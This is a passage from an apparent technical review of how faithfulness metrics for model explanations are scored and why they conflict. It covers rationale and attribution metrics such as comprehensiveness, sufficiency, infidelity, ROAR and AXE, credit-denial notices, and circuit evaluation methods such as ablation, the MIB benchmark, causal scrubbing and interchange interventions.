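| Deletion | The input as features disappear, most important first | The score falls early | Area under the curve |
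| Insertion | A blank or blurred input as features return, most important first | The score rises early | Area under the curve |

### Two scores that prefer opposite explanations

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people had marked the relevant evidence, proposed a pair of metrics for rationales. Comprehensiveness tests whether the rationale includes everything the prediction needed, and sufficiency tests whether it includes enough to reach the prediction. If $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the rationale $R$, and $x^{R}$ is the rationale alone, then

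$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}).$$

High comprehensiveness is good. Confusingly, *low* sufficiency is good, because it means that the model's score hardly drops when it sees only the rationale.

The two can conflict, as in this invented model with three features. The model's score is 0.1, plus 0.5 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 is present. All three are present, so the score is 0.9.

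Suppose one explanation names feature 1, which alone gives a score of 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.3. Without feature 1 the score is still 0.9, because feature 2 makes up for its absence, so comprehensiveness is 0. Another explanation names feature 3, which alone gives 0.4, so sufficiency is 0.5. Without feature 3 the score falls to 0.6, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The first explanation scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, but the second scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

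Even with a longer rationale of two features, no pair scores best on both measures. Features 1 and 3 have perfect sufficiency (0) but a comprehensiveness of only 0.3, while features 1 and 2 have the best comprehensiveness (0.5) but a sufficiency of 0.3.

Infidelity tests the numbers in an attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as

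$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution, a list of numbers, and $I$ is a list of changes to the inputs, drawn from a distribution the evaluator chooses. The product $\phi^{\top}I$ is the drop in the model's score that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two drops, so lower is better.

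An attribution's infidelity depends greatly on which changes the evaluator makes. In the invented model, removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.3, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) has zero infidelity. If the evaluator removes two at a time, only (0.25, 0.25, 0.05) has zero infidelity, and feature 3 goes from most important to least. If the evaluator removes all three at once, any attribution that adds up to 0.8 has zero infidelity, even (0.8, 0, 0). Some attribution methods guarantee this total, which is called completeness, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they pass this test trivially.

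Yeh and colleagues proved several results of this kind. When the changes are tiny and affect one input at a time, the best attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. When the changes remove whole inputs one at a time, the best is occlusion, which records the drop in output from each removal. When they remove larger groups of inputs, weighted in a particular way, the best is the Shapley value, which averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. For the invented model, it is (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). All three are popular attribution methods, so an evaluator's choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

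### An incomplete requirement or unreliable metrics

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why metrics might disagree. People may mean different things by "faithful". They may mean the same thing, but the requirement may leave some choices open. Or the metrics may all measure one agreed quantity imperfectly, with different errors.

They argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, but a rationale or an attribution leaves its claim partly unspecified, so the evaluator has to fill in the rest from the explanation's purpose. They also point out that their formula reproduces each metric's rankings exactly, so the metrics must define different quantities rather than measure the same one more or less well. The invented model fits this account, because its sufficiency and comprehensiveness values conflict even though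 they contain no measurement error.

The argument does less to rule out the possibility that people mean different things by "faithful". The formula covers only metrics that compare a model's scores on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation has to match the model's internal computation would reject that standard, and the eight metrics would not include theirs. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and they probably also need to limit it to metrics that compare scores in this way.

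Other researchers think the metrics are unreliable. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested metrics on perfect explanations of decision trees, and even the best metric was 30% away from the correct value. They concluded that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which concerns health applications, reached a similar conclusion after none of the ten metrics it analysed gave perfect results.

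The two views call for different remedies. If the metrics are unreliable, researchers should repair or replace them. If the requirement is incomplete, someone must still decide what to measure, even with a perfect metric, just as someone using a thermometer must decide whether to measure the temperature at the centre of a bath or at its edge. A metric can have both problems, and specifying well what it should measure doesn't guarantee accurate readings.

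The choice of specification would matter less if one explanation could score best on every metric. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) proved in *DeepFaith* that one explanation can do this for ten common metrics, and they trained a network to produce such explanations. Across 12 tasks, its explanations had the highest overall faithfulness of the methods they compared. But the theorem assumes that a suitable attribution exists. In particular, whenever removing one group of features lowers the score more than removing another, the first group must also have the larger total importance.

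The invented model has no such attribution. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 0.3 and removing feature 2 alone does nothing, so feature 3 must have a larger number than feature 2. But removing features 1 and 2 lowers the score by 0.5, and removing features 1 and 3 lowers it by only 0.3, so feature 2 must have the larger number. One pair of features that can substitute for each other is enough to break the theorem's condition, and such pairs must be common in text and images.

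### What replaces a removed input

Most networks can't run with an input missing, so removing an input means replacing it with something else. DeYoung and colleagues deleted words and closed the gap. Image researchers have used black, grey, blurred or random pixels.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove words from text. They deleted the words, replaced them with a placeholder token, set their internal representations to zero, blocked the rest of the network from attending to them, or averaged the model's predictions over plausible words that another model filled in. With each method, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the accuracy of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the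 altered text was closer to the model's training data.

The placeholder and the attention block worked best. On one sentiment dataset, zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the placeholder did. Filling in plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though those sentences should look the most natural. This may be because a filled-in word can carry evidence of its own. If the other model replaces "dull" with "brilliant", the classifier should change its answer, and accuracy would fall even though the sentence still looks natural.

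Deletion and insertion curves avoid having to choose how many features to name. For deletion, the evaluator removes the features in order of importance, plots the model's score after each step, and measures the area under the curve, where a small area is good. For insertion, the evaluator starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, and a large area is good. If $S_k$ contains the $k$ most important of $d$ features, the areas are roughly

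$$\text{deletion}\approx\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} s\big(x^{\setminus S_k}\big),\qquad \text{insertion}\approx\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} s\big(x^{S_k}\big),$$

with half weight for the first and last points.

In the invented model, features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so only three rankings are really different.

| Ranking, most important first | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
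| 3, 1, 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ranking 1, 3, 2 is the best on insertion and the worst on deletion. It does well on insertion because adding features 1 and 3 is enough to reach the full score of 0.9. It does poorly on deletion because feature 2 keeps the score up until it is removed in the last step.

### Inputs unlike any seen in training

A photograph with 90% of its pixels painted grey is unlike the images a normal image classifier was trained on. If the classifier fails on it, the grey may have hidden information the classifier needed, or the picture may just be too unfamiliar.

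Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had an accuracy of 76.68% on the ImageNet collection of photographs, but this fell to 0.5% when they replaced 90% of the pixels at random. New networks trained on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

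Hase and colleagues think the usual account of the problem is slightly wrong. They argue that, for a particular trained model, the cause of a drop isn't ambiguous, since the evaluator changed the input and the model responded. Their objection is that the response can depend heavily on the random numbers from which training began, although readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned. Suppose someone trains a model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explains each judgement by replacing the word with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so those random numbers will largely determine the model's output for it, and every explanation depends on that output.

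Their remedy was to make altered inputs familiar to the models by adding a copy of each training example with most of the words removed at random and the correct answer unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on altered text.

Training on altered text also changed the faithfulness scores. In one task, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues' best search procedure found small sets of words with an average sufficiency of −1.65 points for ordinary models, meaning that the model was slightly more confident with those few words than with the full text. For models trained on altered text, the best sets scored 14.16. Hase and colleagues attributed the difference to unfamiliar inputs, because a search can more easily find a subset that pushes confidence to an extreme when the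 model has never learned how to treat subsets. Some of the difference may be real, since two models with different training may well rely on different words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the remedy in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. By this definition, an ordinary deletion test on an ordinary model can't show that an explanation is faithful. This strict requirement doesn't help an auditor who has no say in the model's training.

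### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a metric called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. They replace the top 10%, say, with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy. They repeat this for larger fractions. A good method should rank the important pixels highest, so removing them should make accuracy fall quickly.

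They first checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They gave it the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

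On real photographs, the popular method of plain gradients and two popular refinements of it, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. All three had seemed to work when tested without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

The main objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one whose decisions the attribution explained. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR is therefore more a measure of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too.

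That reply is weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. If the original network relied entirely on a dog's ears, a new network trained on images without ears could learn to use the tail, and ROAR would give a bad score to an explanation that correctly named the ears. Hooker and colleagues test many removal levels partly for this reason, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset rather than a single explanation, so it may help a developer choose a method but would be little help to someone disputing one decision.

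### Staying with real data

A more recent proposal avoids altered inputs. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue for on-manifold evaluation, in which a metric depends only on how the model behaves on realistic data. (The "manifold" is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.) They also require the metric to take account of the particular case and model.

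The AXE metric works on tables of data, such as loan applications. For each applicant, it uses only the few features that the explanation ranks highest. It finds the real applicants who are most similar on those features and uses the model's decisions about them to guess the model's decision about this one. An explanation scores well if these guesses are usually right.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to fool LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods. These models based their decisions on a protected attribute such as sex or race when given real records, but on a harmless feature when given the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate to probe a model. In ten comparisons on credit and criminal-justice data, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. A metric that perturbs the supposedly important features and measures the change in output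 did so in seven of the ten, and one that perturbs the supposedly unimportant features did so in three. Both metrics probe the model with artificial records much as LIME and SHAP do, so a model built to fool those methods can fool these metrics too.

AXE has its own limitation because it uses only the dataset and the model's decisions about it. If two models make the same decisions about every applicant in the data, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses income and the other uses a postcode that happens to track income. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), applies AXE to groups of models that perform similarly but may work differently. AXE can separate these models only where their predictions differ. It therefore tests whether the named features *predict*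 the model's decisions, which is weaker than showing that the model uses them. To find out whether a model uses income or postcode, someone has to change one without changing the other, which may well create an applicant unlike any in the data.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) keeps the altered inputs but checks the network's internal features. The network may give the original answer for an altered image by using different features, and then the image's score is poor evidence about the original decision. The paper therefore tests whether the output for the altered image still depends on the features that produced the original prediction.

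### Credit-denial notices

American lenders have to make these choices when they select the "principal reasons" for the notice they send to a rejected applicant. The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act created the duty to send this notice, and Regulation B implements it. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025 and amended Regulation B in 2026, but according to Shanklin and colleagues, neither step changed the notice requirement or its official interpretation.

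The official interpretation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender may not give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. It also may not omit any factor that was a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice is therefore a rationale without numbers, so it can't be scored using infidelity, which needs them.

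The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods for choosing the reasons, but doesn't require any particular method. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues use the framework to examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and that the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the model's score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

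The reference profile supplies the values that replace the applicant's own, as grey pixels do in an image. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the passing score. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and to help the applicant see where it fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, although its published illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each input. The law supports a reference near the passing score but does not require it, since one of the two official examples compares the applicant with everyone who applied.

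Factors that act together are harder to score. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. A missed payment adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The units are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, giving each 2, so a notice that lists the two highest-scoring factors names the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

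Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fail in a different case. If the model adds a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear in the notice. Features 1 and 2 of the invented model have the same structure.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank different notices higher for the applicant in this example. The four factors together add 9.5 to the risk score. The missed payment and the inquiries alone account for 5.5 of this, more than any other pair, so the notice that the Shapley method produces scores higher on sufficiency. But removing the missed payment and the high credit use lowers the score by 7, compared with 5.5 for the missed payment and the inquiries, so a notice that names the missed payment and the high credit use scores higher on comprehensiveness.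 Both notices would name factors that the model scored. The provisions that Shanklin and colleagues cite require the lender to disclose the principal reasons, but they don't determine which pair that is.

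## Scoring explanations of the internal mechanism by intervening on it

Explanations of the mechanism describe what happens between a network's input and output, which a list of important inputs leaves out. Researchers test these explanations by changing the network's internal parts. They can test *where* a calculation happens by checking whether a circuit can perform the behaviour without the rest of the network. They can also test *what* the calculation is by checking whether the network responds to interventions as a proposed algorithm predicts.

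### Running a circuit without the rest of the network

To score a circuit, a researcher first chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that call for it, and a measure of how well the model performs it. The usual measure is the margin between the right answer and a wrong one, which most papers call the logit difference. The researcher then finds the average margin of the full model, $m(N)$, of the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(C)$, and of the model with everything ablated, $m(\varnothing)$. The circuit's faithfulness is

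$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this version in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A circuit scores 0 if its average margin equals the fully ablated model's and 1 if it equals the full model's. Scores below 0 and above 1 are possible.

Suppose, in an invented case, that the full model's margin is 4.0. With mean ablation, the fully ablated model has a margin of 0.5 and the circuit has a margin of 3.6, so

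$$f=\frac{3.6-0.5}{4.0-0.5}=\frac{3.1}{3.5}\approx 0.89.$$

The researcher then repeats the test, this time replacing the ablated activations with values from prompts that have a different right answer. These values push the model towards the wrong answer, so the fully ablated margin falls to −1.0 and the circuit's margin falls to 2.0. Now

$$f=\frac{2.0-(-1.0)}{4.0-(-1.0)}=\frac{3.0}{5.0}=0.60.$$

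Both tests use the same model, prompts and circuit. Changing the ablation changed both the baseline and the circuit's margin. If the baseline had stayed at 0.5, the second score would have been 0.43.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Much of the vocabulary for judging circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object. The study traced this behaviour by hand to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the study the standard for manual tracing.

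In this account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit on three criteria. It should be faithful, meaning that it performs the task about as well as the full model. They ablated everything else, using average activations from prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", where no name is repeated. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin. (They divided one margin by the other without subtracting a baseline.)

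The circuit should also be complete, meaning that it includes all the parts the model uses for the task. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee this, because GPT-2 has backup name movers that become active when the main ones are ablated. A circuit without the backups could still reach the full model's margin. To expose the omission, a researcher can remove the name movers from both the circuit and the full model. The model's backups take over and its margin holds up, while the circuit has no backups and its margin collapses. In general, if $F$ is the average margin and $K$ is any set of parts in the circuit, a complete circuit keeps

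$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(N\setminus K)\big|$$

small for every choice of $K$. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so in practice people test a selection.

Finally, the circuit should be minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. For every part $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that, once $K$ is removed, removing $v$ too makes a large difference to the circuit's margin. $K$ is again needed because of the backups. Removing one backup from an otherwise intact circuit does very little, so each would look unnecessary if tested alone.

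### Removing the circuit

Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do without the rest of the model, but not how much the model depends on the circuit. These two properties correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness for rationales, and again one can be high while the other is low.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore ablate the circuit itself and measure the damage. They call the score "kill":

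$$\text{kill}=\frac{m(N)-m(N\setminus C)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

It is 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate part.

Backups distort this kind of test too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored each group in the indirect-object circuit by the effect of removing it, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensated for the loss of the main group. Philosophers call this preemption. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws. Holding Billy's rock still reveals the effect of Suzy's throw. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did the equivalent by repeating the test while holding various sets of later parts at their normal values, so they could not compensate, and averaging the results. The main name movers then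 scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

A large effect from removal can also be misleading, since removing a part that the model needs for everything will destroy any behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks. They ran EAP-IG, a popular circuit-finding method, on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The circuits it found matched those of the best methods on kill, the uncorrected score, in four of five tasks. But the corrected score was negative in three of the five, so removing the circuit did more harm, on average, to the other tasks than to the one it was supposed to explain. The method had chosen many of the same attention heads for different tasks.

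### The choice of ablation

Researchers have to settle many details before they can ablate anything. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to ablate whole parts or only the connections between them, what values to substitute, and whether to ablate at every token position. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

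They then varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its score substantially. Replacing averages with activations from a single other prompt lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. The score also depended on the order of the two names and rose when the averages came from more prompts. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating the other connections at those positions was probably the most appropriate test. With mean ablation, this gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in the circuit if they had seen scores like this, and might have included different connections.

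*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar differences using the normalised formula. The same 26 heads scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with "optimal" ablation and 0.644 with activations from another prompt. Optimal ablation uses constants trained to keep the ablated model's output as close as possible to the full model's.

These three measure different quantities. Every prompt in the indirect-object task should be completed with a name, so activations averaged over such prompts preserve the information that a name comes next. Mean ablation therefore tests only whether the circuit can select the right name. Zero ablation removes that information, so it also tests whether the circuit can determine that a name is needed. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology", which makes the ablation part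 of the definition of what is being measured.

### Errors that averages hide

Suppose the full model has a margin of 4.0 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has 7.0 on one and 1.0 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4.0, so it scores a perfect 1, even though its margin differs from the model's by 3.0 on each prompt.

Miller and colleagues found something like this with the indirect-object circuit, whose scores on individual prompts varied widely. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Extreme percentages arise easily when the full model's margin is close to zero. If the model's margin is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.0, the circuit has "recovered" 10,000% of the model's margin. For the same reason, the order of averaging matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first and then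 took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging those gave much higher scores. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

An average score can also hide a poor match on the prompts that the model gets wrong, because there are so few of them. Zhang and colleagues scored these separately. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it answered wrongly. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would have reproduced about half of the errors. The circuit usually gave the right name when GPT-2 made a mistake, so it is a good account of how to do the task but a poor one of how GPT-2 fails.

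Small margins may explain this gap. Models tend to make mistakes when their margin is small, and then even a slight difference between circuit and model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. The gap shrank on several multiple-choice tasks and in one case reversed, but it remained on the indirect-object task for every circuit and ablation they tried.

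Most of the missing errors depended on heads that the circuit had left out. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore at particular token positions and added 63 head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that GPT-2 got wrong, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Since the errors made up less than 1% of these prompts, an average over all the prompts would have barely shown the improvement.

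### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes many of these choices so that people can compare circuit-finding methods fairly. It supplies four models, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B, and tasks that include identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic and answering multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, which provides the replacement activations. Entrants submit circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and the organisers score them on prompts the entrants haven't seen.

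Mueller and colleagues noticed that people were using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the parts that help the model do a task, and others wanted every part that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. The benchmark has a score for each. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model, then

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

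The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 over those sizes, and 0 is best.

These hypothetical methods show how the two scores differ. For simplicity, the example omits the fact that a circuit containing the whole model always has a faithfulness of 1.

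| Faithfulness of the method's circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the smaller half of sizes, 1.5 for the larger half | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 at every size | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 up to half the model, then rising steadily to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The second method has the same CPR as a perfect copy, although none of its circuits matches the model. The third has the best CPR and the worst CMD, because its circuits favour the right answer twice as strongly as the model does. The last row shows roughly what ranking the parts at random would produce.

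In the original tests, the best method on average was a form of EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect. Ablating connections one at a time measures each effect exactly, but it took a lot of computation and didn't always give better circuits. One likely reason is that the effect of removing two connections together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, as it does with backups. In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, different teams led on the two scores, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was no clear winner.

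The leading scores have risen sharply since then. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of a model's parts so that the top parts preserve the right answer wherever the list is cut off. In September 2026 the method ranked first on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A perfect copy of the model would score 1. Measured from the fully ablated baseline, these circuits promote the right answer more than five times as strongly, on average, as the full models do. The method succeeds at finding parts that promote the right answer, which is what CPR rewards, but its score isn't evidence that the circuits behave like the model.

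Arora and colleagues describe two flaws in CPR. The margin has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can make up for low faithfulness at others. The score also gives equal weight to equal ranges of size, so circuits with more than half of the model's parts get half the weight and those with less than 1% get about a hundredth, even though small circuits are the ones people hope to understand. Arora and colleagues propose an additional score, compactness, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

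Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method with Matryoshka attribution on the benchmark's public test prompts, using circuits made of whole parts (the 5.6 was for circuits made of connections). Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Their method did better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 over the 12 combinations of model and task, while Matryoshka attribution averaged 0.92. Random rankings of connections had scored around 0.7 in Mueller and colleagues' tests. Matryoshka attribution did better on a third summary, which caps faithfulness at 1 and emphasises small circuits, because its circuits became faithful at smaller sizes.

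The best method therefore depends on which summary score is used, and a claim to lead the benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing the score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, reports only CMD, on which its method RelP came first in three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and second in the other two. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, reports several measures separately because they "need not agree".

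### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Even a perfectly faithful circuit shows only which parts of the network produce a behavior. Ablating the rest of the network doesn't test claims about what those parts do, such as the claim that a certain head is a "name mover". Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests such claims by replacing activations with others that should be equivalent if the claims are true.

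Suppose someone claims that when a network adds 36 and 59, a certain part of it represents only the last digit of the sum. Then nothing else about that part's activation should affect the answer. A researcher can test this by running the network on 36+59 but giving that part the activation it had on 21+44, whose sum also ends in 5. If the claim is right, the network should still answer 95.

The full procedure applies the same idea all the way back to the input. Suppose that, according to the explanation, the part gets its information from two earlier parts, one for the last digit of each number. The researcher then recalculates the part's activation instead of copying it from 21+44. For this calculation, the first earlier part's activation comes from a sum whose first number ends in 1, and the second's comes from a different sum whose second number ends in 4. Parts that don't matter according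 to the explanation get activations from randomly chosen sums. The researcher makes all these replacements over many prompts and measures how much of the original performance is left. A large drop means that the explanation is incomplete or wrong.

Causal scrubbing is a demanding test, but it has two weaknesses. It treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. A vague explanation can also pass too easily. If someone claims that every detail of every activation matters, no two activations count as equivalent, so nothing can be swapped and performance cannot fall. The score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much the explanation rules out.

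### Swapping activations that should change the answer

An interchange intervention also takes an activation from another prompt, but this swap should change the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with schoolbook addition, in which the carry variable is 1 if the ones column overflows and 0 otherwise.

The researcher first proposes that certain numbers inside the network represent the carry, then chooses a pair of sums, such as 17+25, where the carry is 1, and 30+47, where it is 0. The researcher works through the algorithm for 17+25 but uses the carry from 30+47, which gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher then runs the network on 17+25, replacing the numbers that supposedly represent the carry with their values from 30+47. If the network also answers 32, the proposal passes one test. The proportion of tests it passes over many pairs is the interchange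 intervention accuracy. If the algorithm and the network agree under every such intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to changes in the same way.

The choice of pairs affects the score. In randomly chosen pairs, the carry is the same about half the time, so the swap should have no effect, and someone who picked numbers the network never uses would pass all of those tests. Mueller and colleagues therefore drew half of their pairs from cases where the swap should change the answer. They also excluded every prompt the model answered wrongly, so the score doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

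A variable can correspond to a combination of neurons, so researchers usually start by applying a mapping to the activation, such as a rotation, which expresses the same information in new coordinates. They then match the variable to some of those coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the rotation to maximize interchange accuracy.

Even DAS did badly on the carry, with an average accuracy across layers of 54% in Llama-3.1 and 31% in Gemma 2, a small Google model. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, which would fit with the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or that the variable may exist in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A low score is evidence against a particular combination of algorithm and mapping, but it doesn't show which of the two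 is wrong.

DAS did much better on multiple-choice questions. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The test again needed carefully chosen pairs of questions. Suppose the right option is fourth in one question and second in another, and the two questions use different letters for their options. Replacing the first question's position with the second's should make the model give the letter of the first question's second option, while replacing the answer itself should make it give a letter from the second question. In Llama-3.1, accuracy for the position variable averaged 77% and reached 91% in the best layer.

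### When incompatible explanations all pass

Perfect interchange accuracy doesn't rule out other explanations. Both candidate algorithms achieved it in the tiny XOR network studied by Méloux and colleagues. The two can't be reconciled by saying that they serve different purposes or describe different levels of detail, which is why philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing. Méloux and colleagues held both the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, and counted two explanations as incompatible only if they then named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

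An engineer who wants to change what a model does can accept any explanation that predicts and controls its behaviour, but someone who wants to know which of two algorithms the model runs cannot. Méloux and colleagues also discuss adopting stricter criteria, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The completeness test is one stricter criterion, because it can distinguish circuits that perform equally well when intact but respond differently to damage. With any of these approaches, a high score for one algorithm means more if the researcher has also tested plausible rivals and they scored lower.

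### When the mapping does the work

A second objection concerns the mapping between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. It also reports perfect interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task for language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

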